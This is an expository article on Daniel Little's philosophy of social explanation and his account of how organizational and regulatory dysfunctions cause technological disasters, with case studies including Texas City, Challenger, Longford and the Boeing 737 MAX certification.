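# Daniel Little on technological risk and autonomous systems

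## Daniel Little, his blog and his view of organizations as causes

Daniel Little, born in 1949, is a philosopher of social science who studies how sociologists, historians and economists explain events. For many years he has also written about air crashes, chemical plant explosions and other large technological accidents. He argues that these accidents usually have causes in organizations and regulation as well as in the machinery. In early 2023 he also wrote about the chatbot ChatGPT. Little took a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in 1977 and taught at Colgate and Bucknell before he moved to the University of Michigan-Dearborn. He was its chancellor from July 2000 to 31 July 2018, longer than anyone else, according to the university's *Past Chancellors*. He wrote a good part of the work below while running this fairly large organization. He then returned to teaching and left the active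 faculty on 30 June 2025, according to the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2025).

His first books were *The Scientific Marx* (1986) and *Understanding Peasant China* (1989). He then published the textbook *Varieties of Social Explanation* (1991), *The Paradox of Wealth and Poverty* (2003) on the ethics of economic development, and *New Directions in the Philosophy of Social Science* (2016). The most important of his books for his account of accidents is *A New Social Ontology of Government* (2020). He followed it with *Confronting Evil in History* (2022) and *Rethinking Analytical Sociology* (2025). Most of his writing on accidents, however, is on his blog, Understanding Society, which he began in 2007 and which holds about 1,500 posts by his count in *Books*. Little calls the blog "open-source philosophy" and an experiment in thinking. He tries out positions there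 and later revises them, so the date of a post matters. Some of the central arguments also appear in more settled form in a 2012 journal article and in the 2020 book.

### Explaining by mechanisms

Little's writing on accidents relies on causal realism, the view that to explain an outcome is to find its causal mechanism, the chain of events and actions by which a cause brings about its effect. Little (2008), in *Agent-based modeling as social explanation*, contrasted this view with that of the logical positivists, philosophers who took natural science as their model and held that to explain an outcome is to derive it from general laws and a set of starting conditions. In Little's example, neighbors stop returning one another's favors as their village grows into a town. A law would state this regularity, while the mechanism is that people no longer deal with each other face to face, which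 the exchange of favors depended on.

Little's work on accidents follows the causal realists. The investigator works backwards from the failure to the decisions and conditions that led to it, a method called process tracing, and then compares a small number of cases. In *ABM fundamentalism* (2016), Little claims that this approach can refute rival hypotheses, such as the claim that operator error generally causes technological failure. He adds that his own preferred hypothesis, that deficiencies in training, supervision and communication are the most common causes, is also empirical and has competitors. His hypothesis is harder to establish this way, because tracing a disaster backwards can show that poor supervision contributed to it, but not how often poor supervision ends in disaster. Learning that would also require studying badly supervised plants where no disaster occurred.

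### Organizations as causes

Deficient supervision belongs to a plant or a company more than to any one person in it. Little calls such things meso-level causes because they are located in an organization or institution, between individuals and society as a whole. He defines the term in *are there meso level social causes* (2012), where his examples of meso-level structures include IBM and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Such a structure combines people and roles with rules and norms, and has procedures for teaching and enforcing the rules. Calling a structure a cause means claiming that changing it would change something else, a test Little takes from the philosopher James Woodward.

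Little's *Organizational failure as a meso cause* (2012) discusses a military example from *Military Misfortunes*, Eliot Cohen and John Gooch's study of defeats. In 1942 German submarines sank American shipping off the east coast of the United States almost at will. The British navy had already developed effective methods against submarines, and the American navy knew of them. Cohen and Gooch argue that this knowledge did little good partly because there were too few patrol boats early in the campaign, and pilots and crews had too little training. Above all, intelligence was of no use if analysts could not pass it directly to commanders on the scene, or if those commanders did not control the ships and aircraft they needed. The British had an organization that let the navy and air force analyze intelligence quickly and send it at once to those who needed it. To copy it, the Americans would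 have had to make major changes in how their existing organizations worked, and they did not do so in time.

The comparison with Britain strengthens the example because both navies had access to the same methods but were organized differently. They also differed in other ways, including their boats and training, so the comparison does not isolate organization as the cause. Little is suitably cautious, concluding that Cohen and Gooch make a credible case that organizational features caused the failure or contributed to it.

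Eleven years later, in *Are organizations emergent?*, Little (2023) asks whether organizations have properties beyond those of their members. He imagines two chemical plants, Alpha and Beta, which make similar products by similar processes under different parent companies. Alpha has a history of small fires and defective equipment, and had one major fire that harmed dozens of workers and neighbors. Beta has had no major fire in ten years. Investigators find that Alpha's managers have cut costs and staff for years and that its training is poor, while Beta has money for staff, training and maintenance. When interviewed, Beta's supervisors agree that executives would encourage them to interrupt production to clarify an odd temperature reading, while Alpha's strongly disagree. These differences last for decades, even as people retire and are replaced, because newcomers learn the local practice.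 Alpha has more accidents than Beta, although nobody there intends them.

Little concludes that organizations are "emergent in some moderate sense". He mainly means that features such as safety culture persist when personnel change and have effects that no member intends. Alpha and Beta are invented, so they can show only that the idea is coherent. For evidence, he points to case studies of real disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion. A reader of the post objected that a parent company's priorities lie outside the plant, and so are hardly a property of the plant itself. This objection affects where an investigator should look for the cause and who could remove it.

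### The objection that only individuals act

Many social scientists would disagree with all of this. They would argue that people, not organizations, close valves and sign budgets, so an explanation that stops at "the organization" is incomplete. This position is known as methodological individualism. In *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat* (2012), Little discusses the version held by the sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere, who argues that social life exists only by virtue of the people who live it, and that any social fact must therefore be explained by direct reference to what those people do.

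The sociologist James Coleman drew the same idea as a diagram that others have nicknamed Coleman's boat. Coleman would not accept a direct arrow from improving social conditions to revolution. The explanation has to go down from social conditions to individuals, who become frustrated, then across from frustration to aggression, and up again from many aggressive acts to a revolution. By the same standard, it would be illegitimate to claim simply that shortcomings in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lead to safety violations in the nuclear industry. An explanation would have to break down both the shortcomings and the violations into the behavior of particular people.

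Little accepts Demeulenaere's first proposition but denies that the second follows from it. The claim that organizations consist of people is about what exists, and it doesn't settle how far down an explanation must go. He draws a comparison with cognitive science, where everyone agrees that mental processes depend on the brain, but psychologists still explain memory or reasoning without describing neurons. Likewise, one can assert that organizational deficiencies at the Bhopal chemical plant in India caused the devastating chemical release there without reconstructing what each employee did. Little calls this "relative explanatory autonomy" and sets two conditions for it. First, the organizational feature must have microfoundations, meaning that there must be a plausible account of how individuals in their circumstances come to produce it. Second, the feature must be reasonably stable from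 one instance to another. For example, anyone who cites the corruption of a certain type of tax office as a cause needs evidence that offices of that type do tend to become corrupt.

*More on meso causation* (2011) describes what the microfoundations might look like by explaining how rules come to govern behavior. New members learn the rules in training, supervisors enforce them, colleagues set an example and frown on deviations, and managers hand out rewards. Each of these people faces the same pressures from others, so the pattern tends to reproduce itself. Small differences in design then matter a good deal. For example, if the rules require a more senior manager to approve spending, the organization may spend less but also respond more slowly to a threat.

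Little has called his own position "precarious", since he wants to hold both that social life is made up of individuals and that organizations have causal powers. One of his arguments is that good sociologists make causal claims about organizations all the time, but this will not persuade an individualist who thinks they should stop. His argument from composition is better, because it identifies a step in Demeulenaere's reasoning that does not follow. In a 2013 post, Little asks only for reasonable confidence, in advance, that the microfoundations exist. One otherwise sympathetic reader replied that someone ought to trace them empirically at least once. This seems right for accidents in particular, because it is easy to blame "poor safety culture" after any plant burns down, and the phrase explains little unless someone traces how the culture affected what the operators did.

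The dispute also bears on agent-based models, computer simulations of many interacting individuals. Little thinks highly of them for some purposes. In a well-known example by the economist Thomas Schelling, blue residents want a neighborhood at least half blue and red residents want one at least a quarter red; after many rounds of individual moves, a randomly mixed town becomes highly segregated. Repeated runs can also show whether the same pattern keeps returning or whether early chance events lead to different outcomes. But Little rejects the modeler Joshua Epstein's stronger claim, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." He objects that the models simplify the people in them and have difficulty representing organizations at all. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used case comparisons, not simulations, to explain accidents by the properties of organizations. When a reader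 pressed him on whether a model could include a culture of safety, Little (2016) supposed that one could give each simulated worker a number for "safety sensibility" and compare runs with high and low averages. He found this very stark, since it leaves out whatever in the organization makes the number high or low. He also conceded part of the reader's case, that explanations like Perrow's do not show when a growing company begins to need a safety culture or what the smallest effective intervention would be. He doubted that social scientists could close such gaps.

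### The inventory of dysfunctions

Little sorts the causes of technology failures into four groups: behavioral shortcomings, organizational dysfunctions, system failures and regulatory dysfunctions. His starting point on organizations, restated in *Mistakes by organizations* (2023), is that an organization is a loose set of units under weak central coordination, not a single mind that miscalculates. Each unit may act sensibly while the whole goes badly wrong. On his account, no top executive at Ford intended to release a dangerous car, but the company released the Pinto because its departments were only loosely linked. He concludes that "be more careful" is useless advice to an organization.

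*A New Social Ontology of Government* lists what goes wrong in organizations. The book is about governments, but Little also applies the list to companies. These are the main entries.

- A principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting people who act on another's behalf to pursue that other's goals instead of their own. Little finds it throughout government, because a chain of many people lies between a policy and its execution, and each of them has interests and beliefs of their own.
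- Conflicting priorities arise when units of one organization pursue goals that are partly incompatible. In an example that Little (2020) gives in *A new social ontology of government*, the US Commerce Department promotes exports of American technology, including nuclear technology, while other agencies try to limit the spread of technologies with military uses. No "master executive" exists who could reconcile all such aims.
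- Strategic manipulation of information occurs when some members withhold or distort what they know in order to gain an advantage over others.
- Capture by outsiders means that a powerful external group, such as an industry or a lobby, gains control of an organization's decisions. When an industry does this to its own regulator, the usual term is regulatory capture.

The list also includes corruption and failures of communication. Little considers such dysfunctions as natural to organizations as friction is to machines, so managers can reduce them but never eliminate them. In *Organizations and dysfunction* (2019), he gives reasons why they persist. One is that a defect from one point of view may be an advantage from another. A chemical plant where no safety officer has real authority protects workers and neighbors poorly, but it may work very well for owners who care mostly about cost. Managers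 can't correct some other defects, even if they want to, because the organization is too large and its parts too loosely connected. Others survive because a strong faction inside the organization benefits from them.

Little (2022) loosely tested the inventory on the Soviet Union in *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries*, which begins with the theory of the planned economy. Planners decided how many refrigerators, tanks and miles of railway track the country needed. They could calculate how much steel, coal and labor each industry would require using tables of the kind the economist Wassily Leontief devised, and the ministries would then divide the plan into quotas for every plant. Command should have worked there if it could work anywhere, and Little invents an order for ten million toasters to show why it did not. The plants might miss the quota and lie about it, build cheaper toasters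 with one slot, or deliver the full number in useless condition. They might also deliver good toasters but neglect other products, such as electric borscht cookers.

The historical evidence comes from Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich, who studied Soviet archives from the 1930s to the 1950s. Stalin and his circle were the principal. Their agents were the commissariats, the ministries that ran each industry and supervised its plants. A commissariat knew far more about production than the leadership did, and it had good reason to use this knowledge to get easy targets and to give false accounts when it missed them. Plant managers made private deals with one another against orders, and the central offices had few staff and could rarely find out. Heavier punishment gave managers more reason to hide the truth and rely on such deals.

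The archives illustrate principal-agent problems and the manipulation of information well, and conflicting priorities to some extent. Capture by outsiders hardly appears. Officials did lobby for easier orders, and some of the most important commissars belonged to the leadership that gave the orders, but these were insiders. Some Soviet failings also don't belong in a general inventory. Little explains that shoddy goods came partly from quotas that counted only quantity, in a system where customers could not punish a producer by buying elsewhere. He still finds a great deal in common between the Soviet planning agency, the US Environmental Protection Agency and General Motors, but the post offers evidence only about the Soviet side. The case is more persuasive on a narrower point, that principal-agent problems can persist even under a powerful and feared boss. Stalin had powers of punishment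 that no American regulator or chief executive has ever had, and his managers still lied to him about production.

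## Why complex technologies fail, according to Little

Little argues in *Explaining technology failure* (2008) that technology failure is "often or usually a social outcome". Something physical went wrong in each of his examples, but he argues that the root causes often lie in the organizations that design, run or control the technology. He follows Paul Shrivastava's case study in blaming the 1984 Bhopal gas release on persistent failures to train and supervise operators.

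In a later post, *System safety*, Little claims that disasters "usually have a dimension of organizational causation behind them". This claim is easier to defend, perhaps too easy, because organizations run almost all hazardous technology and an investigator who looks for an organizational contribution will nearly always find one. The more interesting claim is that a better organization with the same equipment would probably have avoided the accident.

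Little explains his four groups of causes in *Sources of technology failure* (2023) and adds that most or all of them often occur together. One group concerns regulators, and the other three concern the technology and the people who run it.

System failures arise from how a technology is built and how its parts affect one another. To explain them, Little borrows two ideas from Perrow, tight coupling and complex interactions. Tight coupling means that a fault spreads before operators can diagnose it. For example, a pump fails in a reactor's cooling loop while a valve sticks shut, and in less than a minute the fuel is hot enough to boil away the water. Complex interactions are influences that branch and loop back. If A affects B, C and D, while B and D also affect A, operators who notice something odd can't easily trace where it began. Little also attributes system failures to faulty design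 and to plants that nobody designed as a whole. Many old refineries grew by additions over decades, and no one who works in them fully understands them.

Organizational dysfunctions are defects in how a company or agency manages the technology, and they overlap with Little's general inventory. Relentless cost cutting and a lack of real commitment to safety across the enterprise recur in many case studies. Behavioral shortcomings are lapses by individuals, such as an inspector taking a shortcut or a distracted supervisor forgetting to tell the next shift something important. The two categories are hard to separate cleanly, since a maintenance crew may skip steps because its managers reward speed.

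### The Texas City explosion

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. In Little's account, the instrument that measured the liquid in a tall distillation tower could measure only up to ten feet, the highest permitted level. Above that, it only triggered an alarm, which workers routinely ignored. The operators therefore could not know that the liquid had passed 80 feet, and it rose until it overflowed and caught fire.

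Little cites the 2007 report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which supports his outline but differs on some details. The instrument measured a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of a 170-foot tower. One of the two high-level alarms sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later, while the other never sounded. The reading fell all morning as the tower filled, rather than sticking at its maximum.

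| Time on 23 March | Actual level | Level shown to operators |
|---|---|---|
| After the night shift's filling | 13 feet | about 9 feet (99%) |
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 feet | 8.65 feet (93%) |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 feet | 8.4 feet (88%) |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 feet | 8 feet (80%) |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 feet | 7.9 feet (78%) |

Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) point out in *Texas City Refinery explosion* that the instrument worked by buoyancy and that its calibration did not match the density of the liquid. Once liquid covered the sensor completely, the reading depended on density, so it fell as heating made the liquid less dense. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so a falling number looked normal to him. He had a plausible but wrong reading, whereas Little's version suggests that he only lacked information. This makes the accident a clearer system failure than Little describes.

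Other kinds of causes contributed before the tower was full. Workers had reported the faulty instrument, but supervisors put off the repair because the maintenance schedule left too little time. This was an organizational dysfunction. A supervisor also stopped the required alarm checks for lack of time, then initialed the form as if technicians had finished them, which was also a behavioral shortcoming. The night crew filled the tower well above the level in the written procedure because the level usually dropped during startup and running out of liquid could damage equipment. This practice helps explain why people had come to tolerate the alarm.

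The operator who had filled the tower left about an hour early, and the logbook had a single vague line about what he had done. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. These lapses closely resemble Little's example of a behavioral shortcoming. But BP had no rule about what staff must communicate at shift changes, so the lapses were also organizational.

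The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. with the tower's outflow valve closed. The operator believed he had instructions not to send the heavier product to storage, while his colleagues outside thought the instruction concerned the lighter product. Liquid flowed into the tower for over three hours without any flowing out, and the poorly designed control screen did not make the imbalance clear. The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him, although BP's guidelines called for experienced help during a startup.

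Liquid finally began to leave the tower at 12:59. This reduced the amount inside but also made an overflow more likely for a time, because the hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14. This effect is a good example of Perrow's complex interactions. Tight coupling fits only the last few minutes, because before that the operators had three hours in which a correct reading would have let them stop.

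The overflow opened three relief valves and ran into a disposal drum whose stack vented to the open air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and the vapor exploded, probably when an idling truck backfired. Everyone killed was a contractor in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. The drum's design was outdated. BP engineers had proposed in 2002 to connect it to a flare, which burns such gases safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. An unsafe design is a system failure in Little's scheme, but the decision to keep it was organizational.

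In its final report, BP stressed its personnel's failure to follow procedures, according to the trade magazine *EHS Today* (2005). The CSB thought this missed the underlying causes. BP had set targets for budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005. The central training staff had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and the operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the CSB repeats its conclusion that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had assessed how such changes affected safety. Little needs this kind of claim because it compares the refinery with a better managed version of itself. The claim is a judgment that no one can measure, but it is credible because the cuts bear so directly on what the operators knew and did.

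### Perrow, Leveson, Vaughan and Hopkins

Perrow is more pessimistic than Little about such plants. Downer (2010) explains Perrow's theory of normal accidents in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Every working plant has to tolerate small faults such as stuck valves and blown fuses, but a plant with millions of parts has so many possible combinations of these faults that a disastrous one becomes almost inevitable. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several faults combined, each unremarkable by itself. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. Backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then malfunctioned while its own light wrongly showed that it had worked.

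Little cites Perrow to support his 2008 thesis, but Perrow's theory of normal accidents does not really support it. The theory concerns the structure of the technology and predicts that accidents will happen however well people manage the plant. As Downer notes, Perrow did not count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents, though all three are among Little's main examples. Perrow's ideas are most useful to Little for explaining why operators get confused. He relies more on other authors for organizational causes.

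In *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, Little describes the approach of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who treats accidents as failures of control. A safe system obeys constraints, for example that the power must never be on while an access door is open. Each level of an organization enforces constraints on the level below and needs feedback to know whether they still hold. Controls that once worked can fail as equipment and habits change. On this view, the startup procedure at Texas City was a control that had stopped working, because crews often departed from it and managers neither enforced nor updated it. An advantage of Leveson's approach is that it analyzes valves, supervisors and company boards in the same terms.

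NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after rubber seals in its booster rockets became brittle in the cold. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned against a cold launch, and Little asks why so many talented people went ahead anyway. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the accident, blames the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blames poor scientific communication, and the booster engineer Roger Boisjoly blamed excessive deference to the launch managers. Little is right that NASA's decision-making was at fault either way, but the remedies differ, because better charts would not have helped engineers whom the managers were ready to overrule.

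NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Little recounts in *High reliability organizations* (2019) that senior managers dismissed the evidence of the strike because debris had hit shuttles on many earlier flights. A different part failed this time, but managers reasoned much as they had in Vaughan's account of Challenger, which is fairly strong evidence for an organizational cause. Texas City had a similar history. Its disposal stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, investigated them.

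Little draws most on Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents. In *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), Little discusses Hopkins's study of the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two workers. Technicians had restarted the flow of warm oil into a heat exchanger that had become extremely cold. The cold had made the metal brittle, and it cracked and released fuel. Exxon, Esso's parent company, knew of this danger from earlier incidents. But Esso had moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne in 1992, and nobody on site recognized the hazard. Esso had also never carried out a full hazard study of that part of the plant, which would have required a team to systematically imagine everything that could go wrong.

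Esso blamed its operators for the explosion at its Australian gas plant. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, observes that the parties to the official inquiry chose which causes to emphasize based on self-interest, legal liability and accident prevention. Little emphasizes management because he wants to prevent accidents. That is a sensible reason, but it does not show that management contributed more than any other cause.

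Hopkins also explains why companies with good safety records still have explosions. Executives often measure safety by the number of working days lost to injury. That number mostly reflects frequent, minor accidents like slips and falls, and preventing those does not fix a faulty gauge. Texas City had a very low injury rate before the explosion. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *out of sight out of mind* reports that BP executives flew out to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in April 2010 to give the crew a safety award, and two hours later the rig exploded, killing 11 people.

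In *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), Little describes Hopkins's proposal that companies track the events that come before a catastrophe. Air traffic controllers do this by investigating cases where two aircraft come too close. Drilling companies could do the same with failed cement and with "kicks", unexpected flows of fluid or gas into a well. Hopkins has little faith in campaigns to change how workers feel about safety. He notes that fines got drivers to wear seat belts after persuasion had largely failed. His view is in some tension with Little's frequent appeals to safety culture, although enforcement and reporting lines are also organizational matters, and outsiders can check them more easily than a culture.

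Little applies the same approach to the Soviet Union in *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), where he discusses the 1957 explosion near Kyshtym. A tank of radioactive waste lost its cooling, dried out and blew up, contaminating about 23,000 square kilometers. In one account that he quotes, engineers had turned off the water a year earlier because repairing a broken pipe was too much work. American scientists later doubted that the disaster had happened, partly because engineers knew how to cool these tanks reliably. Little replies that they overlooked how badly the Soviet system managed its plants. He blames the rush to build nuclear weapons, secrecy, indifference to public health and neglect of maintenance. The evidence for neglect is the most direct. Secrecy hid the accident, but he does not trace how it helped cause the explosion. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, adds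 that the CIA also kept quiet about the accident. Little also sees political pressure on engineers and managers as a cause of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The Soviet report to the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the operators' disregard for safety rules, according to Harvard University's *Soviet Disasters*.

### Whether good organization can prevent accidents

If Perrow is right, the only complete protection against normal accidents is not to build certain systems at all. A group of researchers at Berkeley was more hopeful. They studied high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan summarized their view as the belief that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".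 The leaders of these organizations put safety first and provide backups. The organizations also learn from near misses and let the people closest to a danger act on it. Sagan's book contrasts this research with Perrow's theory, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) classes Sagan with Perrow.

The hopeful side's evidence comes from studying successful organizations at one point in time, so it can't show which of their habits made them successful. Members of the original project recall in *Organizing for Reliability* that they studied how these organizations worked at the time and knew little about their past, although all of the organizations had taken many years to become so reliable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson also argue that the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

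In *High reliability organizations*, Little asks whether some practices consistently reduce accidents or whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality", and he leaves the question open. But his practical advice assumes that improvement is possible. He complains that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in their well-known manual, say too little about top managers, who must put safety ahead of cost, and about the need for a powerful safety executive outside the production side of the business. In his post on Longford, he compares Perrow with Hopkins. Both know that refineries change over the years in ways that nobody fully tracks, but Perrow infers that accidents are inevitable, while Hopkins infers that engineers should check every change for new hazards. Little seems to sympathize with Hopkins.

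These positions are more compatible than they look. As Downer points out, Perrow never claimed that most accidents are normal in his sense, so better management might prevent many accidents and still leave some that nobody can prevent. The disagreement is about how many would remain. A large reduction would be worth having at a refinery, but Perrow's advice not to build could still be right for a technology where even one accident would be intolerable.

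### Flawed organizations that had no disaster

Tracing disasters back to their causes leaves out the times when poor management did not lead to one, and there were many at Texas City. The refinery had started the same unit 19 times in the previous five years. Most of those startups departed from the written procedures, and the CSB found that high liquid levels were common too, but none ended in an explosion like this one. If management was poor throughout, it cannot by itself explain why the tower overflowed on 23 March. Little could reply that poor management made a disaster more likely at every startup, and that one eventually happened. This is plausible, but only a comparison with better run refineries would show how high the risk was.

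The objection weakens Little's claim about what usually causes disasters more than his explanations of particular ones, because he works from famous accidents that others had already studied in depth. The objection also makes it hard to say in advance which plant is in danger. In *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), Little describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried for years to assess the management of nuclear plants, with very little success. Management is hard to fit into the commission's main method, which calculates the probability of accidents. Little's thesis is better supported for refineries than for reactors, since, according to a background report for the NRC's safety advisers, evidence that management affects safety is easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

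In *The power of case studies in system safety* (2020), Little defends case studies mainly as training. He proposes a week-long course for executives and is confident that it would help, because his master's students learned to analyze disasters with much more sophistication. Their progress doesn't show that such training reduces accidents. He suggests a better test almost in passing in his post on high reliability, where he says that one could rate organizations on Weick and Sutcliffe's maxims before any serious failure occurs. Rating many plants and then tracking their failures would provide the comparison that the case studies lack.

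### Failures that nobody could have foreseen

Downer argues that some disasters are neither normal accidents nor the result of errors that people could in principle have caught, though most accident researchers assume that every disaster is one or the other. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988. A flight attendant fell to her death. Boeing's engineers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with reinforcing straps, which were supposed to stop any crack before it grew dangerous. They also believed that tiny cracks around the rivets could not reach 40 inches, the limit of the design, between inspections. But under certain conditions many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one long crack, and the straps did not stop it.

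The engineers' belief was false but reasonable, since it rested on extensive laboratory work and decades of experience with aluminum aircraft. Downer calls such failures "epistemic accidents". He argues that no amount of testing can rule them out, because engineers always have to extrapolate from tests to real use. Epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative technology, where engineers have less experience. Unlike normal accidents, they can recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief.

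Little's posts on Hopkins contain a partial answer. Hopkins argues that engineers can prepare for a hazard, such as a reactor losing its coolant, without foreseeing every chain of events that could lead to it. This is a good reply to Perrow, but it works less well against Downer. Boeing had identified the right hazard and built a safeguard against it, but the safeguard depended on the same mistaken belief about cracks. A well-run organization might have inspected its aircraft more often than the theory required, but it would have had no particular reason to.

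The words "often or usually" in Little's thesis allow for accidents like this one. Such accidents are hard to recognize because investigators can nearly always find some organizational fault afterwards. Official investigators of Flight 243 criticized the airline's maintenance program as deficient. Aloha protested that the aircraft had met every relevant federal requirement, and Downer remarks that maintenance everywhere proves messier than its official description when examined closely.

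## Why safety regulators fail: the Boeing 737 MAX and other cases

Aloha's appeal to federal requirements raises the question of how well regulators write such rules and check that companies follow them. On Understanding Society, Little lists several weaknesses that let hazards past regulators. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator's decisions and can keep an expensive safeguard out of the rules. An underfunded agency can have too few inspectors to notice who is breaking the rules, and one with weak enforcement powers may find violations but be unable to stop them. Little's example is the CSB, a slightly odd choice because the board only investigates accidents and recommends changes, while other agencies regulate the plants.

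Staff who move between industry and the regulator (the "revolving door") may go easy on a company that could later employ them, or may bring the industry's view of acceptable risk with them. Legislators who are hostile to regulation can cause several of these problems at once by cutting the regulator's budget and powers. They also tend to favor delegated certification, in which the regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff do part of the safety approval. This saves public money, but an independent engineer may never see a flaw that the company has missed or does not want to disclose.

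### Perrow's pessimism about regulation

Perrow thought American agencies were unlikely to overcome these weaknesses. In *Regulatory thrombosis* (2012), Little summarizes the evidence from Perrow's book *The Next Catastrophe*. For example, energy companies pressed Congress and the NRC to let private firms guard nuclear plants. Even though the guards knew in advance when and how mock attacks would come, half of the attacks succeeded. Perrow wanted stronger agencies but did not expect them to be enough, so he also proposed reducing what needs regulating by keeping chemical plants away from cities and rail tankers of chlorine out of Baltimore.

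Little accepts most of this. He reads Perrow's cases as evidence of the power of American business over Congress and the president, rather than of a defect in large organizations in general. He names France and Germany as democracies that regulate dangerous industries much better. In *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), he adds that complexity and tight coupling, the core of Perrow's theory of accidents, hardly figure in Perrow's account of regulators. An agency might even do better if its scientists, inspectors and commissioners had closer links with one another.

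Little's later cases suggest that the problem is less specific to the United States. In *Testing the NRC* (2019), he quotes a book on the Fukushima disaster, according to which Japan's nuclear regulator encouraged plant operators to send employees to public meetings, where they posed as ordinary citizens and praised nuclear power. In *The Morandi Bridge collapse and regulatory capture* (2019), about a disaster in Italy, he writes that a power imbalance "almost always exists" between large companies and the agencies that oversee them. He does not explain how, if the imbalance is this common, France and Germany escaped it.

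Little thinks public opinion can sometimes push back, but that it is short-lived and local. People on Long Island fought the Shoreham nuclear plant, while people in Chicago and Dallas did not pay much attention. Advocacy groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists last longer. He puts most hope in the press, and in 2019 he predicted that newspaper coverage of the Boeing 737 MAX would almost certainly make aircraft certification safer.

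### MCAS and the approval of the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. As Bourke recounts in *Regulatory Capture at the FAA*, investigators soon identified the technical cause as a malfunction of MCAS, automatic flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

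Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines than older 737s and mounted them farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some maneuvers. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty vane could set it off in normal flight. If the pilots brought the nose back up with the switches on their control columns, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

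Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots who flew older 737s needed only a short computer course, and Loyola University Chicago's *Regulatory Shortcuts Taken in Creation of 737 Max Jets* points out that simulator training would have raised airlines' costs and hurt sales. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure like any other case of the tail moving by itself, and would use two switches to cut power to the tail's motor. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of this procedure after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

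Little's post *Regulatory failure and the 737 MAX disasters* (2019) is mainly about how the aircraft got its approval. Both crews struggled for minutes to regain control, and the Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but when Little wrote the post, about two weeks after the second crash, it seemed that the pilots had had roughly 40 seconds.

The FAA has used manufacturers' engineers to check designs for decades. It once appointed these engineers itself, and they reported to the FAA although the manufacturers paid them. Since 2009 Boeing has held a broader authorization, under which it chose the engineers and its own managers supervised them. The FAA handed much of the work on MCAS to these engineers. Late in development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without giving the FAA a revised safety assessment. The New York Times'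 *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (2019) concluded that the approval process had compromised the aircraft's safety.

### Little's preliminary analysis and the official findings

In May 2019, before there was a final investigation report, Little summarized his conclusions in *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*. He called his analysis preliminary. He concluded that MCAS could fail in foreseeable conditions and that pilots probably lacked the training to override it. In his view, Boeing had put cost and speed ahead of its engineers' judgment, and its internal controls on manufacturing had broken down. He also concluded that the FAA lacked the expertise to find the design flaws and deferred to Boeing, which had a great deal of influence in Congress.

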